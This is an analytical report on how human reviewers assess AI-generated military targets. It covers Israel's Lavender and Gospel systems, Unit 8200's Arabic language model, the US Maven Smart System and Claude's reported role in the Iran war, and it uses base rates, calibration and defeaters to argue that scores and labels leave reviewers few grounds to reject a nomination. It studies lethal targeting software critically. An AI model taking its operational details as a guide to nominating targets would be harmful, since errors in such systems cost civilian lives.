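Many Israeli reviewers do not speak Arabic, so their understanding of a phone call depends on the person or software translating it. Kingsley reports that Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to suspects' calls, while some units used software to transcribe and translate them. The Washington Post described an internal audit that found some Arabic-language systems failed to recognize key slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had meanwhile cut Arabic specialists as it hired engineers, leaving fewer people who could notice such mistakes.

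In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was building its own language model. The training data was about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted conversations. Existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project, and Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as its leader, had spoken about it at a public conference in 2024. This makes the project better documented than most of what officers have said about Lavender.

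The model was meant to let officers ask questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it, so it is not evidence of what reviewers saw in the first year of the war. Some employees of the Israeli company AI21 Labs worked on the model as reservists. The company's co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, said that such models often give answers that make no sense. An officer who received only the answer would need to go back to the calls to check it.

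Unit 8200 already used smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for keywords. Commanders, particularly in the West Bank, could read raw intelligence in Hebrew without waiting for the unit's language centres, and chose people to arrest from the growing lists. This gave more people access to the source material, but a commander who knew no Arabic could not check the translation. Asked about the project, the military said only that professionals lead a rigorous process for any use of technology, to ensure maximum accuracy.

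### The Israeli military's account

In April 2024 the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives required analysts to examine targets independently and verify that each met the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

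The IDF published a longer statement in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. Under its Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure, a trained and authorised human analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The Gospel suggests objects for the analyst's attention. The analyst then examines the basis and validity of each suggestion, using the sources behind it and any other relevant information. Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, however accurate it is.

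Operational commanders, not intelligence analysts, decide whether to strike. They consider legal and humanitarian questions and must weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack separately. The military argues that the tools make this process more reliable because they find recent, relevant sources for analysts, who could not search everything by hand.

The IDF (2025) answered the New York Times in similar terms. It said that it was unaware of any unit treating a Lavender listing as sufficient, and that doing so would breach its protocols. It noted that only three of more than 100 interviewees had made the claim, and said it could not examine what the three knew because they were anonymous. Little can be inferred from that proportion, since many interviewees would not have worked with Lavender. The military acknowledged an "occasional reliance" on a neighbourhood's evacuation rate for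 civilian estimates, but said that its methods had been highly accurate and that it used visual surveillance and other precautions when feasible. It accepted that officers lacked the time or resources for some measures in some phases of the war, but denied that this was unlawful.

### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the dispute is about a written rule on one side and wartime practice on the other, so both sides could be right. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis in Opinio Juris, finds their accounts at least partly consistent, since in both, software gathers data and a human takes over from there. The article argues that gathering data is not analysis, so what matters is whether anybody analysed the data afterwards. The army could have had a procedure that required this analysis and officers who skipped it.

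The military's rule is that Lavender cannot be the sole basis for a target. The reported cut from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one fits that rule, because one piece would still be required. If reviewers ever checked only that the target was male, somebody broke the rule or set it aside, because being male is not evidence of being a militant.

Abraham's sources described a sweeping approval to rely on the lists, which suggests the decision came from the officers' superiors. But the IDF calls the same behaviour a breach, which would put more of the blame on the officers themselves.

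The military also told Kingsley that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. To do so, they had to know what the analyst had relied on. The Washington Post's sources said that senior commanders did not receive this information, though an officer closer to the analyst may have had it.

The two sides contradict each other more directly over what Lavender does. The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the scores that both Abraham's and the Washington Post's sources described. The military might mean that Lavender is only the database and that another program calculates the scores, but a reviewer would see the same number either way.

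### What anonymous testimony can establish

The dispute returned in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. The film therefore adds fewer than 24 new witnesses, and a claim that appears in both the film and the earlier reports may come from the same person.

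The IDF first responded that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served in the army. Two weeks later, a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the later ones (i24NEWS, *IDF*, 2026). In a fuller rebuttal on 1 October, the IDF repeated that the interviewees usually referred only to limited, initial stages and so speculated about the rest (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026).

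This objection is fair when applied to what the soldiers say about how commanders weighed civilian deaths or whether somebody later cancelled a strike, but it is weak against their accounts of their own work. The military's own procedure requires an analyst to examine the sources at the early intelligence stage, so people who served there are the right witnesses to whether analysts did. If an analyst skipped that step, someone at a later stage could correct the omission only by going back to the intelligence.

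The directors do not think a lack of information was the main problem. They describe an officer who heard families, with a television on or a baby crying, in hundreds of homes that he then cleared for bombing. His access to source intelligence was unusually good. The directors believe the orders permitted the deaths he could foresee, so that hearing a family gave him no grounds to reject the target. The IDF rejects this interpretation and says its directives prohibit intentional strikes on civilians and require forces to reduce harm to them as far as feasible.

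The soldiers have a practical reason to hide their names, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to the Washington Post. Abraham has said, in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. The second group has less reason to invent failings, although someone proud of the work might exaggerate how many targets he reviewed. All of them chose to talk to a journalist, and officers who spent hours on each file may have had less to tell.

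Accounts given to three news organisations make it likely that, early in the war, some units approved people as targets on little more than a Lavender listing. The accounts don't establish how many units did so, for how long, or how many people died as a result. To find out, investigators would need the wartime orders to analysts and the computer logs of which files each analyst opened before approving a target.

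## What do American reviewers see in the Maven Smart System?

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, shows an analyst the drone video or satellite image in which a computer has detected something. It is less clear what the system shows the lawyers and commanders who decide later. The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public, so its screens are better documented than those of Lavender or the Gospel. But the March 2026 demonstration did not show a reviewer opening the evidence behind a nomination or rejecting a nomination. Much of what outsiders know about Maven's daily use comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026.

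### Boxes on drone video

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones filmed far more than anyone could watch. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, Manson says that analysts sometimes got through as little as 4 per cent of the footage. The project used computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects in pictures, to mark objects in the video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first version reached the Middle East in December 2017 and picked out people, vehicles and different types of building in video from ScanEagle drones.

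A reviewer using this display sees the label and the picture together, so they can tell if the software has mislabeled a bus as a tank. But the video may not show who is in a vehicle or why it is there.

Manson says that many early users did not believe in the AI and found the displays distracting. The AI's accuracy varied widely. Trajectory Magazine cites about 80 per cent after a week of trials. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Manson's book puts the first models below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Both accounts can be right, because such models usually do best on footage that resembles their training data.

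### Somalia and the vehicle at Barisha

In the same month, the military introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia. Its first models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Shabibi (2026) examined what happened to civilians there afterwards in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the casualty-recording group Airwars. The Intercept also published the study, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

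Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the full article, Airwars counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the second. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

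Most of the increase in deaths came from the number of strikes, which rose 2.4 times. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Maven could have contributed to both, since its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the counts don't show how much of either increase was due to Maven rather than other changes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, forces could then attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, and other agencies did less vetting beforehand.

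Those rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes strikes under the looser rules. Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm, but so much else changed that these counts could hardly have proved a benefit even if there had been one.

The counts also do not show how much analysts relied on the detections, because they do not include how many boxes analysts accepted or dismissed. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. This suggests the military was more willing to try unproven software there, though analysts may still have checked what it found.

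The study's best evidence about reliance is one strike in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. While most surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

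If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as a threat. An analyst could have confirmed on the video that the box marked a vehicle and still not known who was inside the vehicle. It remains unclear how much the commander checked between the detection and the attack.

### One map for many sources

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, wanted more than boxes on video. He imagined a map with white dots, each showing a place's coordinates, its elevation and the intelligence on it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson calls this idea "a kind of Google Earth for war". Google was to build it, but chose not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Cukor then took the idea to the data company Palantir, and the result was the Maven Smart System.

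An early form of the review took place in a 2020 exercise. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg report, describes soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina looking at satellite images that a program had just scanned. The program proposed a target, and the soldiers agreed that it was a decommissioned tank. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers could see the source imagery and identify the target from it.

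*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to the map in 2024. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Potential targets that computer vision finds in live video or satellite feeds appear in yellow boxes. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or places on the no-strike list, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

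The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* lists vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles among the things that Maven can identify automatically. Stockpiles can be harder to check than vehicles. An analyst can usually recognize a tank in an image, but an image of a warehouse roof does not show whether there are weapons inside. The analyst would need other sources, which are easier to find when they are joined on one map.

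Manson says that the 18th Airborne Corps used to have humans at six steps, including the assessment of the collected data, and that with Maven it cut the number to two, the decision to act and the action itself. People could still supervise the automated steps, but software could now produce part of the assessment that the person deciding received.

### How accurate are the detections?

According to the same 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse in other surroundings.

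Snow had already exposed this weakness after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when American troops in Germany used Maven to look for Russian tanks and the algorithms failed to recognise them. Engineers collected new satellite images and retrained the models, which then improved considerably. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. They could notice this because they were looking at the images, and a commander who received only the finished list would have been much less likely to do so.

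The 60 per cent figure is hard to apply to a single box because it could mean two things. Maven may have found 60 per cent of the objects present, in which case it missed many but might seldom have been wrong about those it marked. Or 60 per cent of its labels may have been correct, in which case a reviewer should expect four in every ten to be wrong. The second meaning would be far more worrying for a reviewer deciding whether to accept a nomination.

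The test also compared software alone with people alone, whereas in use people review what the software has marked. Together they could do better than 84 per cent if the people catch the software's mistakes and the software finds things they would have missed. They could do worse if the software's suggestions lead people to accept boxes they would otherwise have doubted.

A later claim is more favourable but less precise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its partners have benefited from improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no figures and does not name the objects, terrain or weather. Models could plausibly have improved a good deal after 2024, but a reviewer looking at a particular box needs to know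 how the model performs on that kind of object in those conditions, which a general comparison with humans does not show.

### From detection to nomination in three clicks

On 12 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated the Maven Smart System at a Palantir conference. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a transcript and captions for each screen.

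The first screen was a satellite map of Woody Island in the South China Sea, with rings around it marking weapon ranges. The next was drone video in which the software had drawn red boxes around vehicles. A right-click on one of them opened a menu with the option "Nominate to board". Stanley described the whole action as "left click, right click, left click". Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* also quotes these words.

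The vehicle then became a card on a target board, which looks like the software office teams use to track tasks. Cards move across columns labelled deliberate, dynamic, pending pairing, paired, in execution, pending BDA and complete. Pairing means matching a target to a weapon, and BDA is battle damage assessment. No column is labelled vetting or validation, though those checks could take place before a card moves on. Stanley said each column involves a different kind of decision, but the talk did not show anyone making those decisions.

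The software then recommended a unit to carry out the strike. The user could adjust how much weight it gave to the match between missile and target, the time to reach the target, distance, fuel and munitions, but none of these settings concerned the strength of the evidence. The best match was an armoured vehicle called STRYKER1, which could engage in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The screen identified its target as a "Computer Vision Detection". A later reviewer would know from this label that software had found the target, but the label does not describe the target vehicle or give a reason for attacking it.

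The final panel showed the result of the strike, with more than 95 per cent beside "destroyed" and the same figure beside "no collateral damage". The percentages were probably confidence levels, but the talk did not explain whether an analyst or a program had assigned them, or on what evidence.

The demonstration was meant to show how the system saves time, so the lack of a rejected target does not prove that rejecting one is difficult. It does show what the designers thought worth improving. According to Pirate Wires, a technology publication, Stanley said early detections had achieved little because staffs were still passing information around on whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email. His remedy was a list of nine questions to ask about any decision before adding AI to it, including what data the decision requires, how the user will interact with that data, and how much the tool reduces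 human input. The list has no separate question about whether the user can check the output against its sources, though that could come up under the one about interaction.

### Can the reviewer open the image or report?

An analyst who nominates a vehicle from the video view has the video on the screen. CSIS adds that users can switch easily between sensor types without leaving the platform, and that people remain responsible for validating AI-generated labels. Probasco writes that the system highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. This suggests that the analyst at the start of the process can normally examine the picture behind a detection, and may be able to compare it with other sources.

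It is less certain what a lawyer or commander can open when the same vehicle appears as a card on the board. Probasco reports that the system can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance. This lets allies work on the same platform without seeing everything, but two reviewers of one target may have different evidence. If the invented cold store had a card, one officer might be able to open the November 2025 image of the market stalls, while another might see only the words "militia depot" and a map position.

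Supporters of the system say it makes checking easier. According to Manson, they argue that the military has never tagged its data so well, and that users can audit it in depth while headquarters follow what units in the field are doing. That is an advantage over printouts from separate terminals. But military ethicists told Manson that people may still come to trust the targets on the screen without fully understanding the data behind them.

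CSIS goes further, claiming that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is the small team that matched the performance of a much larger one, which is a measure of efficiency. To support the claim about judgement, CSIS would need to know how often each team nominated the wrong target.

It is not publicly known whether a card links to every image and report behind it, whether it shows how old they are, or whether the system records which of them a reviewer opened before approving the target. Probasco left out operational details because American forces still use the system. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced during the Iran war, according to *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who studies AI, told Manson in March 2026 that he was not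 sure exactly how the military was using Maven in Iran.

### Imagery reports without human hands

The NGA marks images for analysts and now also issues some intelligence products that no person has worked on. In Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, NGA director Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth describes a template that surrounds each of these products and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

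The label includes a grid that shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or did both. Software fills in the grid automatically for each product. Whitworth said that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed to know the machine's role so they could assess the risk and perhaps ask more questions.

The reports that reached senior Israeli commanders in the Gaza war reportedly had no "machine-generated" label. An American commander who sees that label on an image report can ask whether an analyst has looked at it. Whitworth seems to want this in at least some cases, since he listed targeting among the activities where a human may need to check the model's work.

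But a reader who knows that a machine interpreted an image still does not know how often the machine is wrong about such images. The agency would not release the template or its full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the template also includes an error rate or the date of the image.

The label might also not reach the reviewer. The NGA feeds Maven's detections into many other platforms, and it said in a press release that troops can use its computer vision directly through Maven. A detection that arrives as a yellow box, or as half a sentence in a summary, may no longer have the template around it. Whether the Maven Smart System preserves the information in another form is not public.

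### Summaries and rankings by language models

Maven uses computer vision to add boxes to images and language models to process text and the records that other software produces. Palantir began connecting language models to Maven's classified networks in late 2024. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can sift through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe one tool for analysing documents that users upload, another for building assistants that can access a unit's own information, and a third for creating new functions without writing code.

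Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. In an example from a March 2026 Palantir blog post, Maven received detections from drone sensors, and an AI assistant turned them into insights and recommended next steps.

A language model's summary puts another layer between the reviewer and the picture. Suppose computer vision labels three refrigerated vans outside the cold store as military trucks on three different days. A language model could accurately summarize those labels as "repeated military traffic at the site". A reviewer might recognize the vans at once in the images, but the summary alone would give no reason to suspect a mistake, and the repetition would make the claim look stronger.

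American staffs used these tools heavily in the war. Breaking Defense reports that Maven's users at one point used about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) in a day. Classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next. These figures do not show how much of the text concerned targets, or whether reviewers read the summaries instead of the reports or used them to find the right report faster.

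### What did Claude do in the Iran war?

The language model in Maven during the war was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS writes that Anthropic's models had powered all the system's language-model functions up to that point. Press reports gave different impressions of whether Claude had chosen targets.

*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, stated that Maven had suggested targets, given precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It said that pairing Maven with Claude had sped up the campaign, but it attributed the suggestions to Maven, which contains much software besides Claude. Klare attributed the target lists to the combined system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence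 officers.

In 2022 American officers sent Ukraine the locations of Russian forces, as many as 267 in one day, and called them "points of interest". They avoided the word "target" because they used it only for something that had gone through a formal process, and because Washington did not want Russia to regard the United States as a party to the war. By that definition software cannot create a target, because people have to approve it first. The statement in the New York Times is therefore compatible with Claude having proposed places to attack.

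Manson told Bateman that language models were speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision. A Central Command spokesperson had told her that various AI tools helped generate points of interest. Many of the locations came from neither kind of model. The Post's sources said a large number originated in Israeli intelligence, and a former senior defense official said the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades.

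Most likely, computer vision detected objects, databases supplied many of the fixed sites, and Claude helped officers search and summarise the material and pick out places of interest. Claude may also have helped rank them, but the reports do not separate its role in the ranking from that of Maven's other software. Nobody has publicly traced a particular nomination to Claude. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. By then the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to CSIS, that label requires the Pentagon's suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work.

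In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) argues that the attention to Claude was misplaced because the targeting ran on Maven. Baker is right that the press concentrated on one component of a larger system. But if Claude wrote the description of a site that a lawyer or commander read before approving a strike, what it included affected that person's grounds for objecting. In its account of the language-model tools, CSIS mentions no label on their text like the one the NGA puts on its imagery products.

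## What grounds for rejecting a target does a score or label leave?

A reviewer has grounds to doubt a nomination if there is evidence that its claim about the target is false or that the support for the claim is unreliable. A reviewer who sees only a label has no evidence of either on the screen. A score gives the reviewer slightly more, because it comes in degrees and the system that produced it may have a test record. But a test record describes thousands of cases together, so it rarely gives a reviewer a reason to reject one nomination and accept the next.

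### Evidence against the claim and against its support

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses "defeater" for information that removes someone's justification for a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the belief that they all are. Simon, who is reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's claim but does not show that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

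The file on the invented cold store contains both kinds of evidence. The November 2025 image of vans and market stalls is a reason to think that the building is not a weapons depot. The note that the informant is untested and heard the story from a cousin gives no reason to think the building is harmless, but it weakens the case that it is a depot. This second kind of evidence can also justify a rejection, though a reviewer may feel otherwise. The law of war requires the attacker to verify that the target is military, so a nomination fails if the evidence no longer supports it, even if nobody has shown what the building is used for.

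Pollock also describes two patterns of reasoning that reviewers routinely use. One is the statistical syllogism: most people on a list are militants, so this person on the list is a militant. The other is temporal projection: a building was a depot in 2021, so it is a depot now. Both are reasonable until a defeater turns up. The first inference no longer supports its conclusion if the person drives an ambulance and the system often mistakes ambulance drivers for militants. The same is true of the second if the building has been sold. A reviewer can raise these objections only after learning about the ambulance or the sale.

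The reviewer must also know what the nomination rests on. *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* (Sturgeon) describes a pollster who finds that 87 per cent of 1,000 Texans plan to vote Republican, then learns that they chose their answers by tossing coins. Sturgeon argues that undercutting depends on what people believe about the source of their beliefs. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) disagrees about conclusions that people infer from evidence, and treats Sturgeon's cases as a separate kind of defeat. On either account, a commander who knows of a fault in Lavender cannot use it against an intelligence report that does not mention software. Senior Israeli commanders reportedly received reports of this kind.

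### What each display leaves

The forms of display differ in which of these grounds they leave open. For the cold store, they would leave the following.

| What the reviewer sees | Evidence that it is not a depot | Evidence that the support is weak |
|---|---|---|
| All four source items | The vans and stalls | The untested informant, the old truck image, the vague phrase "the parts" |
| Target folder | The vans and stalls, if the analyst included them | The dates on the images |
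| Database entry | A separate entry for the market, if one exists and the reviewer finds it | Only the general risk that entries are out of date |
| Summary | None | The vagueness of "several sources" |
| Label | None | None |
| Score of 0.87 | The 13 per cent chance of error that the number implies | Any known faults of the system |

The table leaves out what reviewers know from other sources, which they may be able to draw on whatever the screen shows. When the screen shows only a label, that knowledge is their only grounds for rejecting a target. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes an American Patriot missile crew in the Iraq war whose system identified an incoming aircraft as a missile. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado jet. A British inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including the way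 the system classified targets, the rules for firing and the fact that the Tornado was not broadcasting its identity. The label "missile" gave the crew no reason to suspect a friendly jet, but someone who knew that a Tornado was on its way home might have had a reason to.

Reviewers may also read too much into what a display leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of people who assume a flight doesn't exist because a database doesn't list it, which is sensible if the list is complete. A reviewer who treats a target display the same way will assume that nobody had doubts because it shows no warning, when the display may have no field for doubts.

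Software can directly show a reviewer a reason to distrust a score. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, includes a mock-up of a submarine periscope display. In it, the software cannot determine whether a fishing boat is civilian or military. A heatmap over the picture marks the areas that influenced each classification and shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score. The user can then discount that score. The heatmap works here because the user can see the boat and recognise a harpoon. A list of the factors behind a person's score would be harder to judge without the phone records it came from.

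### Objecting to a number

A reviewer who has only a score can reject every target below a threshold. This requires no judgement about the individual case, and the software could do it before any reviewer sees the list.

A reviewer can also distrust the system as a whole. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight. Such distrust is an undercutting ground for rejecting a target, but it applies equally to every nomination, so a reviewer who acted on it consistently would reject them all, including the correct ones.

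The remaining ground for rejecting a target is the reviewer's outside knowledge. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that people can second-guess AI if its task is narrow enough for them to know roughly what the results should look like. An officer who has watched one town for a year may know its buildings that well, but it is much harder to know which of several thousand strangers belong to an armed group.

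### Calibration

A system's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 87 of every 100 nominations scored at 0.87 are correct. Checking this requires many past cases, so a reviewer cannot tell from one nomination whether its score is calibrated. Some scores are not probabilities. Lavender reportedly rated people from 1 to 100, but the published accounts do not say whether a rating of 87 meant an 87 per cent chance of being a militant.

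A calibrated score can still be useless. If 3 per cent of a population are militants, a system that gave everybody a score of 0.03 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell militants from other people. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore separate calibration from sensitivity, which is how well a system's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. Engineers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but greater sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves for the tools that American courts use to predict violent crime that rescaling does not change who is flagged if it keeps people in the same order and the threshold is moved to match.

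A system can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for a particular group. Its scores might be too high for displaced people, who change phones and addresses often, and too low for everyone else. A reviewer who knew about this fault and knew that the person was displaced would have good reason to discount the score, but could learn neither fact from the score alone.

The US Air Force has described a test in which an experimental target-recognition program was badly calibrated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The testers then gave it data from a second sensor, almost directly overhead, in which it had to find several missiles. Simpson said that the program was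 then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data.

Rejecting everything below 80 per cent would have given little protection, because a reviewer would probably still have accepted most of the wrong answers. But a reviewer who knew that the sensor had changed could have doubted the whole batch, and one who could see the images might have noticed that some contained no missile. The figures are a general's rounded summary, and Defense One does not report how many images the test used, so they are good evidence that confidence and accuracy can diverge, but not of how often they do. Newer systems may cope better with a change of angle, but they can still encounter conditions that their training data did not cover.

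### One million people

Even a system with a good test record can be wrong about most of the people it flags if true targets make up only a small share of the population it searches (a low base rate).

Suppose a system searches 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. It flags 90 per cent of the members and 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
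| Flagged | 27,000 | 97,000 | 124,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 873,000 | 876,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 124,000 flags, about 22 per cent, are correct. The system is nine times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, but non-members outnumber members by more than 32 to one, so most flags are wrong.

The same system could produce a much better figure in a test. If the developers tried it on 50 members and 50 non-members, it would flag 45 of the members and 5 of the others, so 90 per cent of its flags would be correct. A reviewer who applied that figure to the 124,000 people would greatly overestimate the share of correct flags, even though the developers had reported their result honestly.

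Pollanen gives a general formula for this. The likelihood ratio, LR, is the chance that the system flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags a false one. If the base rate is π, the share of flags that are correct is

1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

In the example, the base rate π is 0.03 and the likelihood ratio LR is 9, so 22 per cent of flags are correct. At the same base rate, the ratio would have to be about 32 for half the flags to be correct, and 291 for 90 per cent. Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

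A stricter threshold usually raises the share of flags that are correct, but the system then misses more members. If a stricter threshold flagged 60 per cent of the members and 1 per cent of the others, it would produce 18,000 correct flags and 9,700 wrong ones. About 65 per cent of the flags would be correct, and the system would miss 12,000 members. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong flags to accept for each member found.

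### What "90 per cent" means for a list

The result is very different if 90 per cent of the people on a list are true members. A list of 37,000 would then contain 3,700 errors. Abraham's sources gave this 90 per cent figure for Lavender, based on the army's own check of a sample. The Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy at West Point, calls the remaining 10 per cent an "error rate". That phrase could also describe the system in the worked example, which wrongly flags 10 per cent of non-members and produces 97,000 errors. A reviewer therefore has to ask what an error rate is a percentage of.

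It is hard to make a list of militants 90 per cent correct when few people are militants. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, and the internal Israeli database described earlier listed 47,653 of them as active militants. If that was the true number, Lavender would have needed to be about 400 times as likely to list a militant as a non-militant to reach 90 per cent. That is possible, because a name in a captured membership file is far stronger evidence than anything in a court record. But the training team's reportedly loose definition of membership would also have made 90 per cent easier to reach.

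Even at 90 per cent, an officer cannot reasonably conclude that each person on the list is a militant. Pollock discusses the same problem in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that every ticket will lose, because one must win. Likewise, an officer who approved all 37,000 people as militants would know that about 3,700 of them were not. The officer can conclude only that each person is probably a militant. Whether that is enough to justify an attack is a legal and moral question.

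### Fifteen coincidences

A display that lists the reasons for a flag can seem more convincing than it should. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 things about each person, such as places visited or calls made. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one by coincidence. The chance of matching 15 particular items chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and in a city of one million innocent people, about 226 would match 15 or more.

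A reviewer looking at one of those 226 people would see 15 suspicious matches and might find it hard to believe they were all chance. To judge them properly, the reviewer would need to know that the system had checked 1,000 items. By the same calculation, lowering the threshold from 15 matches to 12 would raise the number of innocent people flagged from 226 to about 5,500.

The calculation assumes that the matches are independent. But a person who lives next door to a militant may share a mosque, a phone mast and several acquaintances with him, so one innocent fact can produce many matches. A reviewer who can open the records may notice that all 15 matches come from the same address.

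### One more report

Suppose a reviewer finds an informant's report naming one of the 124,000 flagged people as a member. Such reports are ten times as likely to exist for a member as for a non-member, and the system has not used them. Before the report, the odds that the person was a member were 27 to 97. The report multiplies the odds by ten, to 270 to 97, which raises the probability from 22 per cent to about 74 per cent.

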